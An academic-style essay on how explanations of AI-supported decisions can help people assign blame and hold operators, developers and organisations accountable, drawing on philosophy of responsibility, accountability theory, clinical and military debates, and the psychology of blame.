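# Explaining AI-supported decisions so that people can assign blame, judge morally and hold each other to account

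## Blame, accountability and explanation: the background

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Judges consult such systems in bail hearings, hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, employers to sort applicants, and armed forces to propose targets. The operator is the person who receives the output and acts on it. The affected person is whoever the decision falls on, and may never see the software. When one of these decisions goes badly, people ask how the software reached its output. They also ask who decided, what that person knew, what else they could have done and which rules applied. Computer scientists have mostly worked on the first question. An older literature in philosophy, law and public administration addresses the others, though much of it is not about computers.

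Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without anyone deciding the individual case. A lift controller, for example, sends a car to the ninth floor without anyone approving the trip. Under decision support, a person approves the output and could in principle refuse it. The distinction is less clear in practice. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) point out that developers intend most AI systems to work alongside human decision-makers, but that some of these systems make the decisions anyway. In hiring, software determines which applications an employer reads. An applicant it screens out has been rejected by an automated decision, even if the employer's policy describes the tool as support.

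Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists some requirements for a person to have a real part in an AI-supported decision. The person must be able to understand the system's proposal, which takes some familiarity with how that particular system works. They must also weigh the moral and legal aspects of each case and have enough time to do so. An operator who can't meet these requirements still signs, so a process that is close to automation is recorded as decision support.

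### Responsibility, blame and liability

People use "responsible" for quite different relations between a person and an outcome. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) complain that debates about AI rarely distinguish them.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding of these relations. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), a hurricane is to blame for destroying a harbour, but nobody thinks the hurricane did wrong. Moral responsibility requires an agent who has certain capacities and exercised them in the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not be morally responsible for it, whereas someone who flipped the switch knowing about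 the explosives would be.

Philosophers call the difference between the two switch-flippers the epistemic condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes it as a cognitive property that an agent must have to be responsible for something. The version that matters most for AI-supported decisions requires that the person knew, or should have known, the morally relevant facts. Because "should have known" is enough to meet this condition, an operator who never looked at the date on a satellite image may be honestly ignorant and still at fault.

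Blame is a response to an agent over something bad. Philosophers dispute what the response consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their theories into four groups. These treat blame as a judgement, as an emotion such as resentment, as something that essentially includes a desire or a change of intention, or as whatever serves a certain function, such as protest. George Sher gives an example of blame without emotion, in which a modern reader blames Nero for the burning of Rome but feels no resentment. Defenders of the emotional theories answer that such a reader is only judging Nero blameworthy. Explanations bear most directly on the judgement, because new facts can show that a judgement is mistaken. From here on, blame therefore means a moral judgement against an agent for something bad. That judgement should change with what the agent caused, intended, knew and was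 able to do, and with the agent's duties.

Answerability means being open to the demand for one's reasons. A patient may ask a doctor why she diagnosed cancer, and the doctor owes a reply. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, illustrates the limit of answerability with the question "Why are you so short?" Nobody can justify their height, so the question can at most be a request for causes. A technical explanation of an AI system gives causes, because it describes how the model's inputs or internal workings produced its output. A reason explanation gives the considerations for and against a decision, as people do when they justify themselves. A doctor who can say only that the software scored the scan as malignant has told the patient what led to the diagnosis, but the patient wanted to know what supports it. The score can also be a reason if the doctor can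 say why it deserves weight for this patient.

Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or a duty to compensate under the law. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), an early paper on machines that learn, illustrates the ordinary division of responsibility with a candle. People who burn down their own house while using a candle properly are responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Someone can also be liable without being to blame. Under strict liability, where the claimant need not prove fault, the manufacturer can owe compensation even if no one in the firm did anything wrong.

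### Accountability to a forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A doctor who appears before a medical disciplinary tribunal after an error is accountable in this sense.

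The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that publishes documentation about its model is being transparent, but it has been held to account only if a particular body examines the documentation and can question the company about it. Bovens requires that the actor may face consequences, because otherwise it could hand over information without committing to anything. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are still good at securing redress. Accountability is also retrospective, so when a government consults citizens before it buys a system, that counts as participation, which may be valuable for other reasons. A forum that meets after a decision can still influence it, because officials who expect hard questions adjust their conduct beforehand.

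Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum: political ones such as parliaments and voters, courts, administrative bodies such as auditors and ombudsmen, professional peers, and the wider public with its interest groups. They want different information and apply different criteria, so an agency can satisfy its auditor and then lose in court. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. It suggests that a single explanation will not suit every forum.

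Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation. Software fits this role badly because it has no obligations and nothing to lose. A forum can use a system's explanation as evidence, but a person or an organisation has to justify the decision.

Moral philosophers use the word "accountability" differently, which causes confusion. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) argues that a full theory of responsibility needs three conceptions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises them as follows: attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability the agent's evaluative judgements, and accountability the agent's degree of regard for others. Suppose an official rejects a disabled person's claim for support on a system's advice. A critic might think the official is callous by nature, think the official weighed the evidence poorly, or be angry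 that the official never took the claimant seriously. Any one of these complaints can be right while the others are wrong. Shoemaker's difficult case is the psychopath, who may be able to weigh reasons but be incapable of regard for other people.

Smith replies to Shoemaker in a paper with the same main title, arguing that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In Smith's view, what Shoemaker calls accountability is answerability in cases where the agent has broken an obligation to someone, and attributability is not a form of responsibility. Much of the dispute depends on cases like that of a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. Shoemaker thinks her care reflects on her even though it isn't based on reasons she could defend. Smith thinks it is based on a reason, her shared history with her son, but admits to seeing no rational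 way to settle the disagreement.

For AI-supported decisions, the two theories overlap heavily because both require an operator to be able to give reasons. On Shoemaker's theory, if regard for others is a separate matter, whoever judges the operator would also need evidence that the operator paid attention to the affected people when making the decision. A neat list of reasons written afterwards may not show that. From here on, "accountability" has Bovens's meaning.

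### Missing and misplaced responsibility

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility, because a machine's behaviour was beyond their control or knowledge. The term comes from Matthias, and the argument for it starts from the premise that people are responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose among alternatives in light of them. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control by specifying what the device will do. Operators who run the device accordingly accept responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible for any departure from the specification. A machine that keeps learning after delivery disrupts this arrangement, because no one can write down in advance what it will do.

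Matthias illustrates the point with a Mars vehicle. In the first case, a technician on Earth steers it by radio through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to travel, and it falls into a hole. Most people would excuse the technician. In the second case, the vehicle steers itself using records of the terrain it has already crossed, and it falls into a hole without the technician having given any command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle based its choice on data it gathered on Mars, long after the programming was over. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face a gap that the traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge.

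Having a person approve every output of a decision-support system does not by itself settle who is responsible. Matthias considers this arrangement for a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. He dismisses it in a footnote because the system is meant for places that have no senior pathologist, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. But many institutions now do have a person work alongside the machine, which weakens his argument. Whether that person's approval makes them responsible depends on whether they knew enough and had enough control.

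Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias identified only one of four responsibility gaps, the gap in culpability. A doctor who cannot explain her diagnosis to a patient because the software behind it is opaque to her leaves a gap in moral accountability. A public agency that lets discretion pass gradually to outside data analysts, whose work citizens can hardly scrutinise, leaves a gap in public accountability. Engineers and managers who look only at a system's technical benefits leave a gap in what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. The two philosophers also deny that learning machines are the root cause of these gaps, because bureaucracies have produced gaps in culpability without them.

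Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it becomes hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Committees draft a policy, other offices amend it, and people leave before anyone sees that it has failed. Bovens describes the result as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

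When many hands have contributed to an outcome, a forum can hold the organisation itself to account, as courts often do, without asking who did what. It can take a hierarchical approach and hold the person at the top to account. It can take a collective approach and treat every member as answerable for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to square with modern moral intuitions: in the fraud at Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, a director who ordered secret accounts was in a very different position from a statistician who merely processed data. Finally, the forum can judge each individual by their actual contribution. Thompson argues that the hierarchical and collective approaches distort the notion of responsibility, and defends a personal approach based on causal and volitional criteria, each with its own kinds of excuse. Bovens also thinks the individual approach is morally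 the most adequate. It surely requires the most evidence, since the forum has to find out what each person contributed, and AI increases the number of people involved. For a car with automated driving, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, other drivers whose data train the system, and the agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers.

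In a responsibility gap, nobody is a fit target for blame. People can also wrongly blame someone who had limited control over an automated system's behaviour. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this problem, drawing on several high-profile accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the technological system is protected and the nearest human operator takes the blame, whether by accident or by someone's intention. An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner and the safety driver in an Uber car. An operator who signs off a system's recommendations could easily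 end up in the same position.

Some scholars deny that there is a gap. Lima and colleagues report the view that algorithms, however complex, are tools whose behaviour is only the sum of what designers and users chose. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, reaches a similar view by comparing artificial guardians from myth with mechanical automata and early computing machines. Radanliev attributes the ethical failures in all of these cases to human design choices and poor governance, and places responsibility with the people who design and delegate. This may well be right about where responsibility ought to lie, but it is of limited help to an inquiry because it does not identify which person is responsible, and Radanliev grants that opacity and limited control complicate the attribution.

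### Two families of explainable AI

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the workings of AI systems understandable to people. Lima and colleagues divide its efforts into two families, both of which supply technical explanations. The first is transparent models, which a person can read directly, part by part. The second is post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the output because nobody can read the model itself.

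Advocates of explainable AI hope that explanations will let people trace responsibility back to designers and users. Lima and colleagues suspect that post-hoc explanations may do the reverse. If software appears to give reasons for its decisions, people may start to see it as something they can blame and overlook the developers. Whether people react this way has to be tested in experiments. Even a flawless technical explanation covers only the software, and leaves out what the operator knew and who had the authority to say no.

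### The clinic example

A hypothetical case, simple enough to calculate with, includes most of these difficulties. A decision support system relies on old imagery and wrongly flags a clinic as a military site. The system, an analyst and a legal adviser each approve or reject the building as a target, and two approvals are enough for a strike. All three approve.

The analyst and the legal adviser are both answerable, since each can give, or fail to give, reasons for approving. Whether either deserves blame depends on details the story omits: whether the screen showed the date of the imagery, whether checking it was the analyst's job or the adviser's, and how long they had. Each also has the excuse that two approvals were enough, so rejecting the strike alone would not have stopped it. The people who supplied the old imagery and those who wrote the two-approval rule cast none of the three votes,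 and a hurried inquiry could easily overlook them and blame the analyst, who sat closest to the screen.

The example counts the system as a vote, which is a simplification. Software has no authority to approve a strike, and Buddeberg reports that most philosophers think AI systems cannot bear responsibility because they lack freedom, higher-level intentions and the ability to act on reasons. The example also treats the system's flag as independent of the two human votes, but in real decision support the flag would come first and influence both. The simplification lets us measure the system's causal contribution on the same scale as the people's, but it does not assign the system any blame.

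## Deciding whether an explanation is needed, and who needs it

Explanations cost money to build and take time to read, so a project team should decide early whether its system needs them. In the clinic example, the analyst might have caught the mistake if shown a reason for the flag, test results on how often the system errs on old imagery, or just the date of the picture. Each would take different work to provide, and researchers disagree about which of them a person needs to be responsible for a decision. Some philosophers want operators to have the system's reasons, while many people in defence and medicine would rather have a system that has been shown to work.

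### From responsibility to explanation

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue for explanations in stages, using the example of Herbert, a human resources manager, and April, a Black woman who applies for a management post. In the first case, fully automated software ranks April last because of her race and gender. No person excluded her, so there may be nobody she can blame. Baum and colleagues give two reasons for closing this responsibility gap. People who expect blame have an incentive to be careful. April also has a claim to justice that the victim of a natural disaster lacks, because people set up and ran the system that harmed her.

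April might blame the developers, or whoever bought the software. They would be indirectly responsible, through some earlier fault such as careless testing. Baum and colleagues doubt that blaming them will often work. Many people contribute to such a system, which makes it hard to find the one at fault (the problem of many hands). Even a well-tested system can go wrong when unusual features of a case combine, and developers often lack the data on protected characteristics that they need to test for bias. They may even have built the least biased system possible, in which case they did nothing wrong, but April still suffered a biased decision.

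The company should therefore often keep a human in the loop, so that the software recommends and Herbert decides. He is then a candidate for direct responsibility, but he must also meet the epistemic condition, which Baum and colleagues apply to actions under a description. If Herbert follows a biased recommendation from a system that a trustworthy body has accredited, he knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her, so he isn't responsible for the discrimination. An explanation can put him in a position to know. If it cites her race, the discrimination is obvious. If it cites her college, her hobbies and her zip code, he may notice that the college is historically Black and check how the system rated similar candidates.

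Their other argument for explanations concerns cases where the person and the system disagree. Herbert has read the top ten applications himself and put April among his best three, but the system leaves her out of its three. She has relevant experience, great grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad, which are good but not conclusive reasons to hire her. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, in which case Herbert's reasons for hiring her would count against her. Without an explanation, he can't tell which is true, so his decision is arbitrary either way.

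Baum and colleagues see a dilemma here. When Herbert and the system agree, or when his own reasons are conclusive, the recommendation is pointless. When they disagree and his reasons are inconclusive, the recommendation could improve his decision, but without an explanation he no longer knows what he is doing and so isn't responsible.

The claim about agreement seems too strong. A second opinion that agrees can rightly raise Herbert's confidence, and an unexplained disagreement can prompt him to recheck the file or consult a colleague. Baum and colleagues also concede that Herbert has a good reason to defer to the system if it has usually been right where he was wrong. They reply that he and the system may have equally good track records, and that for a task like hiring it can be hard to establish a track record at all. An employer rarely learns how the rejected applicants would have done.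 Their argument is therefore most convincing for decisions where nobody can easily check afterwards who was right.

To resolve the disagreement, Herbert has to compare his reasons with whatever produced the recommendation. Baum and colleagues distinguish disagreements of fact, such as how much experience April has, from disagreements of relation, where both sides accept the facts but give them different roles. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the school. Because of the bribe, the system gives her degree no weight, and it also counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert ignores the degree too, but he is unscrupulous and counts the bribe in her favour as evidence of rich connections. A counterfactual explanation would tell him that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the school. He still couldn't tell whether the bribe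 cancelled the value of her degree, counted against her, or both, and he agrees only with the first.

A reason explanation would settle this by stating how strongly each consideration counted for or against her and which considerations cancelled or weakened others. Software has no reasons in the ordinary sense, so Baum and colleagues use the word loosely for the information that played this role in producing the output. They leave much of the work of extracting that information from real systems to future research.

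They conclude that giving explanations to a human in the loop is one good way to secure responsibility, though there may be others. They accept a responsibility gap for film recommendations, where the stakes are too low to justify the effort of closing it, and perhaps for self-driving cars that outperform human drivers and leave no time to hand over control. They reject such a gap for lethal autonomous weapons.

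Baum and colleagues favour a human in the loop partly because this person is easy to identify as a candidate for blame. That should make a project team cautious, because the same is true of the operator in a moral crumple zone. They avoid the problem by insisting on the epistemic condition, since Herbert isn't to blame for what he couldn't have known. An organisation that puts a human in the loop without providing the explanation creates a moral crumple zone.

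### Predictable systems and well-drilled teams

Soldiers already rely on weapons whose individual actions they can't explain. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) points out that many autonomous weapons contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar emissions, and a close-in weapon system assesses threats mainly by speed and heading. Someone can use such a weapon responsibly if they can predict its behavior, which means knowing when it works and when it doesn't.

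For systems that really are opaque, Wood considers what role a human plays. If nobody supervises the weapon during its mission, nobody is there to read an explanation, and a list made beforehand of everything that might influence the weapon would be either too long to use or incomplete. If a person supervises the system or approves its actions, they can read an explanation but may have very little time. A short explanation may omit the factor that misled the system, and a full one may require training in computer science to understand. Explanations can also mislead. In an example Wood borrows from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, two heatmaps mark the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for a label, and the map for "Siberian husky" looks much like the map for "transverse flute".

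Wood prefers to think of the operator as a handler, like the handler of a combat assault dog. Nobody can inspect the dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it predicts its behavior better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, and Wood can tell whether Buddy is looking for somewhere to relieve himself or for food that might poison him. A written guide to the six would hardly help a stranger, who doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. Wood concludes that opaque military systems need dedicated handlers who train with them from an early stage. Explanations may undermine the use of dedicated handlers by leading people to believe that anyone can operate the system, and explainability may become a "check box" that gets a system into battle when nobody is competent to handle it.

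Wood's historical example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface and failures of cooperation between units. He argues that better communication would have prevented it, and that a better explanation of how the software worked would have been irrelevant. Wood still wants engineers to have as much explanation as possible, because it helps them train systems and find out why one has gone wrong.

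The emphasis on training is persuasive, but the Buddy example supports explanation more than Wood allows. As Wood says, what the owner must do depends on the reason for the sniffing, so familiarity is valuable here because it tells the owner that reason. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether understanding comes from long acquaintance or from a display. In decision support, acquaintance holds only while the system and its surroundings stay much the same, and a software update could undo it. An inquiry also can't examine a handler's feel for a machine. In the clinic example, knowing that the system tends to err on old imagery would have helped the analyst only if the screen showed that this particular flag relied on old imagery. Even a well-trained team needs some information about the individual output, though not necessarily an account of the model.

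### Whether proven accuracy is enough

There is a similar dispute in medicine. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither consensus nor a trend over time. They treat the bioethicist Alex John London as the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first. London argued in 2019 that doctors often don't know why their treatments work, that rigorous testing is often more reliable than theories about mechanisms, and that choosing a less accurate test leads to avoidable illness and death. Others on this side add that doctors prescribe paracetamol and many antidepressants without fully knowing how these drugs work.

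Critics reply that the results of drug trials carry over to new settings better than those of machine-learning trials. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but couldn't grade many of the images from a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor. Critics also say that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient she is relying on, even if the drug's mechanism is obscure, whereas with a black box she can't tell which facts led to the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that the doctor can compare her patient with the people in the training data, and for that she needs to know how the developers built and tested the system. This answer works well for age or ethnicity, but less well when the mismatch lies in something that nobody thought to document.

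They also give a mathematical argument. Let *A* be the set of all possible algorithms for a task and *E* the subset that are explainable. The best algorithm in *E* is also in *A*, so it can't outperform the best algorithm in *A*. Requiring explainability therefore can't raise the best attainable performance and may lower it. The argument is correct, but a hospital chooses among the few products on sale, and the most accurate of those may well be explainable. The software's accuracy also differs from that of the doctor using it, and explanations don't reliably remove the difference. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

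Both sides discuss a model that treated asthma as protective against severe pneumonia because hospitals had been giving asthmatics intensive care, which kept more of them alive. Supporters of explainability cite this as the kind of error that explanations expose. London replies that the model reflected the risk of death under standard treatment, and that with data on treatments even a simple system would have learned how dangerous asthma is. But someone had to see what the model had learned before anyone knew which data to add, so the case is good evidence that developers need explanations and weaker evidence that doctors treating patients do.

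Opponents of requiring explanations say that informed consent has only ever required patients to know an intervention's risks and benefits, not how it works. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors routinely treat illnesses of unknown cause, and that about half the recommendations in clinical guidelines are based only on expert opinion. On liability, supporters fear that a doctor sued for following a black box's advice couldn't show that the advice was reasonable. Opponents reply that the legal test is whether the doctor acted with reasonable care, given all the other information she had.

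Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments rule out black boxes that decide autonomously, but don't make explanations necessary where a clinician decides. They complain that many advocates of explainability confuse using AI with obeying it. Their position depends on the clinician having other evidence to weigh, but Herbert also has other evidence and is stuck because it is inconclusive. Clinicians can often learn from a biopsy or the course of the illness whether they or the system was right, and over many patients this shows them how far to trust the system. Hiring and targeting usually give much poorer feedback, so an accuracy figure is less useful there.

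Many clinicians share the preference for evidence. For *Building a house without foundations?*, McLennan, Fiske and Celi (2024) interviewed 59 intensive-care professionals in 24 countries between December 2021 and August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Most were not troubled by black boxes and cared far more about evidence that a system was safe and helpful. One physician did not really understand dialysis machines but trusted their safety monitoring. An anaesthetist who was used to monitors with secret, patented algorithms was content with them given "a feeling for the limits", a position close to Wood's view of handlers. Others called explanations essential, including a nurse who thought that if she had to be able to explain her decisions, the computer should too.

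Most interviewees also thought that responsibility stays with the clinician as long as AI is one tool among several. The vast majority weren't using AI in practice, so their views reflected expectations more than experience. Many worried that staff would come to depend on AI and stop using their own judgement. That would undermine the accuracy argument, which relies on clinicians judging independently.

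### What the public preferred

Members of the public also preferred accuracy to explainability, but only in medicine. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 jurors, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and deliberating. In each of four scenarios, they considered three automated systems and voted for the one they thought the institution should choose.

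| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as human experts | No explanation, more accurate than human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the kidney scenario, jurors compared the patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know they have won but doesn't care about the order of the balls. In the recruitment scenario, they doubted that any job had a single best candidate, which made accuracy less important, and they thought rejected applicants could learn from feedback. In the criminal justice scenario, they connected explanation with fairness, and some doubted that software could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend.

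Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their comparison between settings. The witnesses in the medical scenarios included a kidney patient waiting for a donor, while those in the other two were people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff. Jurors in the recruitment scenario therefore never heard from a rejected applicant. The organisers also built a trade-off between accuracy and explainability into the choices, although in practice a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one. By contrast, 88% of physicians in a survey of 170 preferred explainable systems, but they weren't asked to give up any accuracy in return.

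Still, the witnesses alone are unlikely to explain differences this large. Everyone agrees that a rejected kidney is a failure, but people argue about who deserved a job or who is dangerous. An accuracy figure settles less when people dispute the standard for a correct decision. No scenario was military, but deciding whether a building is a lawful target looks more like the criminal justice scenario than the kidney one.

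### What operators owe to the people affected

Even when a system is accurate, its operator may be unable to explain a decision to someone who asks. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) starts with what the operator knows. Aristotle includes the instrument among the things an agent can be ignorant of, and a judge who relies on a risk score without knowing how the software produces it is ignorant in this way. Coeckelbergh then argues that the operator is also responsible to someone, the "responsibility patient", who is affected by the action and may demand reasons for it. A judge who can't explain a longer sentence therefore lacks knowledge she should have and also wrongs the prisoner. Others can demand reasons on an affected person's behalf, as relatives do after an air crash.

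On this view, only people can answer the demand. A technical explanation matters because it helps them do so, and the software only has to be transparent enough for that purpose. Coeckelbergh recommends asking those affected what they want to know, since people choose what to explain according to the listener. Buddeberg likewise counts the obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons as a dimension of responsibility. Having people give the answer also matters if, as some fear, explanations that seem to come from the machine lead people to blame it.

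Coeckelbergh and Wood differ most over speed. Wood notes that few people object to missile defences that act without human approval. Coeckelbergh asks whether society should permit such automation at all where decisions are made too fast for anyone to ask "Why?" in time.

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues instead that the explanation should go to whoever uses the system, because its purpose is to let a person accept or overrule the output. A loan applicant who learns that her debt-to-income ratio counted against her can't judge whether it was high enough to justify refusal, but a lending specialist can. Robbins allows that applicants may need explanations for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake. The two positions are compatible because controlling a decision and answering for it are separate tasks, and a single explanation may not serve both well.

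### A procedure for choosing

A team should consider the decision before the software. According to Robbins, a decision needs an explanation if it can do harm, whatever process produced it. A parent can expect a child to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she danced. When a bank's software flags a card payment as fraudulent, the customer can confirm the payment and the harm is small, so accuracy is enough and no explanation is needed.

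Robbins says the same of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. He reasons that it can't cause harm, because any arrest it misses would have gone unnoticed without it. He overlooks the operator who comes to rely on the alerts and listens less closely. The team should therefore ask what happens when the output is wrong and the operator trusts it.

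Robbins also sees a problem with demanding explanations for harmful decisions. He argues that people can check an explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable, and that in that case programmers could write those considerations into ordinary rules and do without machine learning. This goes too far, because Herbert can recognise a zip code as a bad reason without being able to write a complete formula for choosing managers.

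Next, the team should write down what the operator should do when they disagree with the system. If tests under realistic conditions show whether the operator or the system is usually right, the results can guide the choice between them. If there are no such tests, or if the case may differ from those tested, the operator needs to know the reasons for the output. The team can then go through the audiences one by one, using the entries below as starting points. A law that grants a right to an explanation overrides these entries.

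| Audience | What they must decide | How soon | What would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to follow this recommendation | Seconds to days | Both, if there is time to read reasons; otherwise validation evidence, learned in training |
| Commander, or a civilian manager | Whether to deploy the system, where, and with which operators | Before deployment, and again when conditions change | Mainly validation evidence from similar conditions |
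| Developer | What to correct | Before release, and after each fault | Both, with technical explanations in full detail |
| Investigator | Who knew what, who could have acted otherwise, and whether the system was defective | Weeks to years afterwards | Both, with records of development and use |
| Affected person | Whether to accept the decision, contest it or seek redress | While a challenge can still change something | An explanation from a responsible person, with validation evidence if reliability is in dispute |
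| Public | Whether to allow such systems, and under what rules | Before adoption, and at each review | Validation evidence, with a general account of how people and software reach decisions |

The investigator's needs are easy to underestimate. According to one paper that Blackman and Veerapen quote, court experts will probably want training and validation information, clinical test results and regulatory approvals more than any explanation the system generates. Nobody can reconstruct all of this after an accident, so the team has to plan for it now, even though the operator will never read most of it.

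In the clinic case, the commander needed error rates on old imagery before anyone adopted the two-approval rule. The analyst needed the date of the picture and the reason for the flag before approving, and survivors would need someone who could tell them why three approvals went through. If the analyst had only seconds, no explanation would have made that approval a real decision. The commander would then have to allow more time or accept responsibility for a process that is effectively automated.

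## Listing what the explanation must contain

An operator, an investigator and a survivor need different explanations of the same decision, but they all draw on one set of facts, and a project team has to plan in advance what that set will include. The psychology of blame describes what people want to know before they judge someone, so it is a better starting point than what engineers can extract from the software, which is where technical methods usually start.

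### What people ask before they blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) observe in *A Theory of Blame* that people can call an act wrong without saying why, but must give grounds for saying that a colleague deserves blame. Blame can damage the person who receives it, so communities restrict its use. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes these restrictions as standards of evidence. Any evidence for or against blame is therefore a good candidate for inclusion in the explanation.

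The path model of Malle and colleagues puts this evidence in order. A person first notices an event that broke a norm. This is easy, and even psychopaths, who don't care about norms, can do it. The person then asks whether an agent caused the event. If a storm caused it, they may be sad or angry, but they have nobody to blame. The agent must also be able to understand norms and adjust to them, which is why people don't blame infants. A system that flags buildings also lacks this ability.

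People next consider whether the agent acted intentionally. If so, they consider the agent's reasons. A doctor who amputates a limb to save a patient has a good reason, and even a mistaken belief can justify an act if the belief was sensible. If the event was unintentional, people blame the agent only if they think the agent had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. The ability to prevent an event includes the ability to foresee it, so the epistemic condition belongs at this step.

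In the clinic example, the route depends on how one describes the event. The analyst intentionally approved the building as a target because it seemed to be a military site. But nobody intended to hit a clinic, and under that description the questions are whose job it was to check and whether they could have found out that the building was a clinic. An explanation has to cover both descriptions. The analyst's sincere reason for approving the target doesn't settle whether the belief behind it was sensible.

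Defences against blame depend on the same steps. A driver who hits the car in the next lane might say that it was in the blind spot, or that swerving was the only way to miss a girl on the crossing. Malle and colleagues would class the first claim as an excuse, because it denies that the driver could have prevented the accident, and the second as a justification, because it gives a reason for an intentional act. To check these claims, people need to know what the driver could see and whether there was a girl on the crossing. If an explanation leaves out one of the steps, nobody can check the defences that depend on it.

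The path model has no step called "responsibility", because Malle and colleagues consider the word hopelessly ambiguous. A team should also keep it out of its own list, because two people could agree on every fact and still answer "Who was responsible?" differently.

### Evidence and objections

In experiments that Malle and colleagues report, people read short descriptions of bad events and could ask any questions before deciding who or what was to blame. When they knew only that something bad had happened, they mostly asked who or what had caused it. When they knew that a person had caused it, they asked whether it was intentional, and when they knew it was, they asked for the person's reasons. After unintentional events, they often asked about prevention, but also about background details and other people's involvement. In a second version, the experimenters offered particular facts, and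 people were quickest to accept the kind the model predicted, even with only two seconds to choose.

Another experiment tested whether the path splits. People read that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most assume was an accident, and said how much they blamed him. They then learned either his reasons for doing it or whether he could have prevented it. They took longer to revise their judgement after hearing his reasons, as expected if they had to go back and start down the intentional path.

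These comprehensive tests come from the laboratory that proposed the model. There is also little evidence on duty, because most studies use stories in which the agent obviously had one. The few studies that varied the duty found a considerable effect, and people in higher positions received more blame for harm they failed to prevent. More research on this step would be valuable for AI-supported decisions, where the duty to check is often the unclear part.

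The main objection, made in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000), is that people react spontaneously to a harmful event and then review the evidence in a way that favours blame. In one of Alicke's experiments, people considered a speeding driver more of a cause of a crash if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide a present for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that people may have inferred that the man with the cocaine drove less carefully. The experiment did not measure such inferences, so it can't show which explanation is right.

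In another of Alicke's experiments, which resembles the clinic case, a homeowner shoots a man who is going through his daughter's dresser. People blamed the homeowner less if the man turned out to be a burglar with a long criminal record than if he was the daughter's boyfriend. Alicke and his co-authors think the outcome distorted people's judgement. Malle and colleagues point out that the homeowner who shot the boyfriend also had a false belief, and that people may suspect someone with a false belief didn't check enough. In a study they cite, false beliefs increased blame even when no harm followed. The people investigating the clinic strike will know from the start that the analyst was wrong and may suspect carelessness. They could be right, but only evidence of what the analyst could see before the strike can confirm it.

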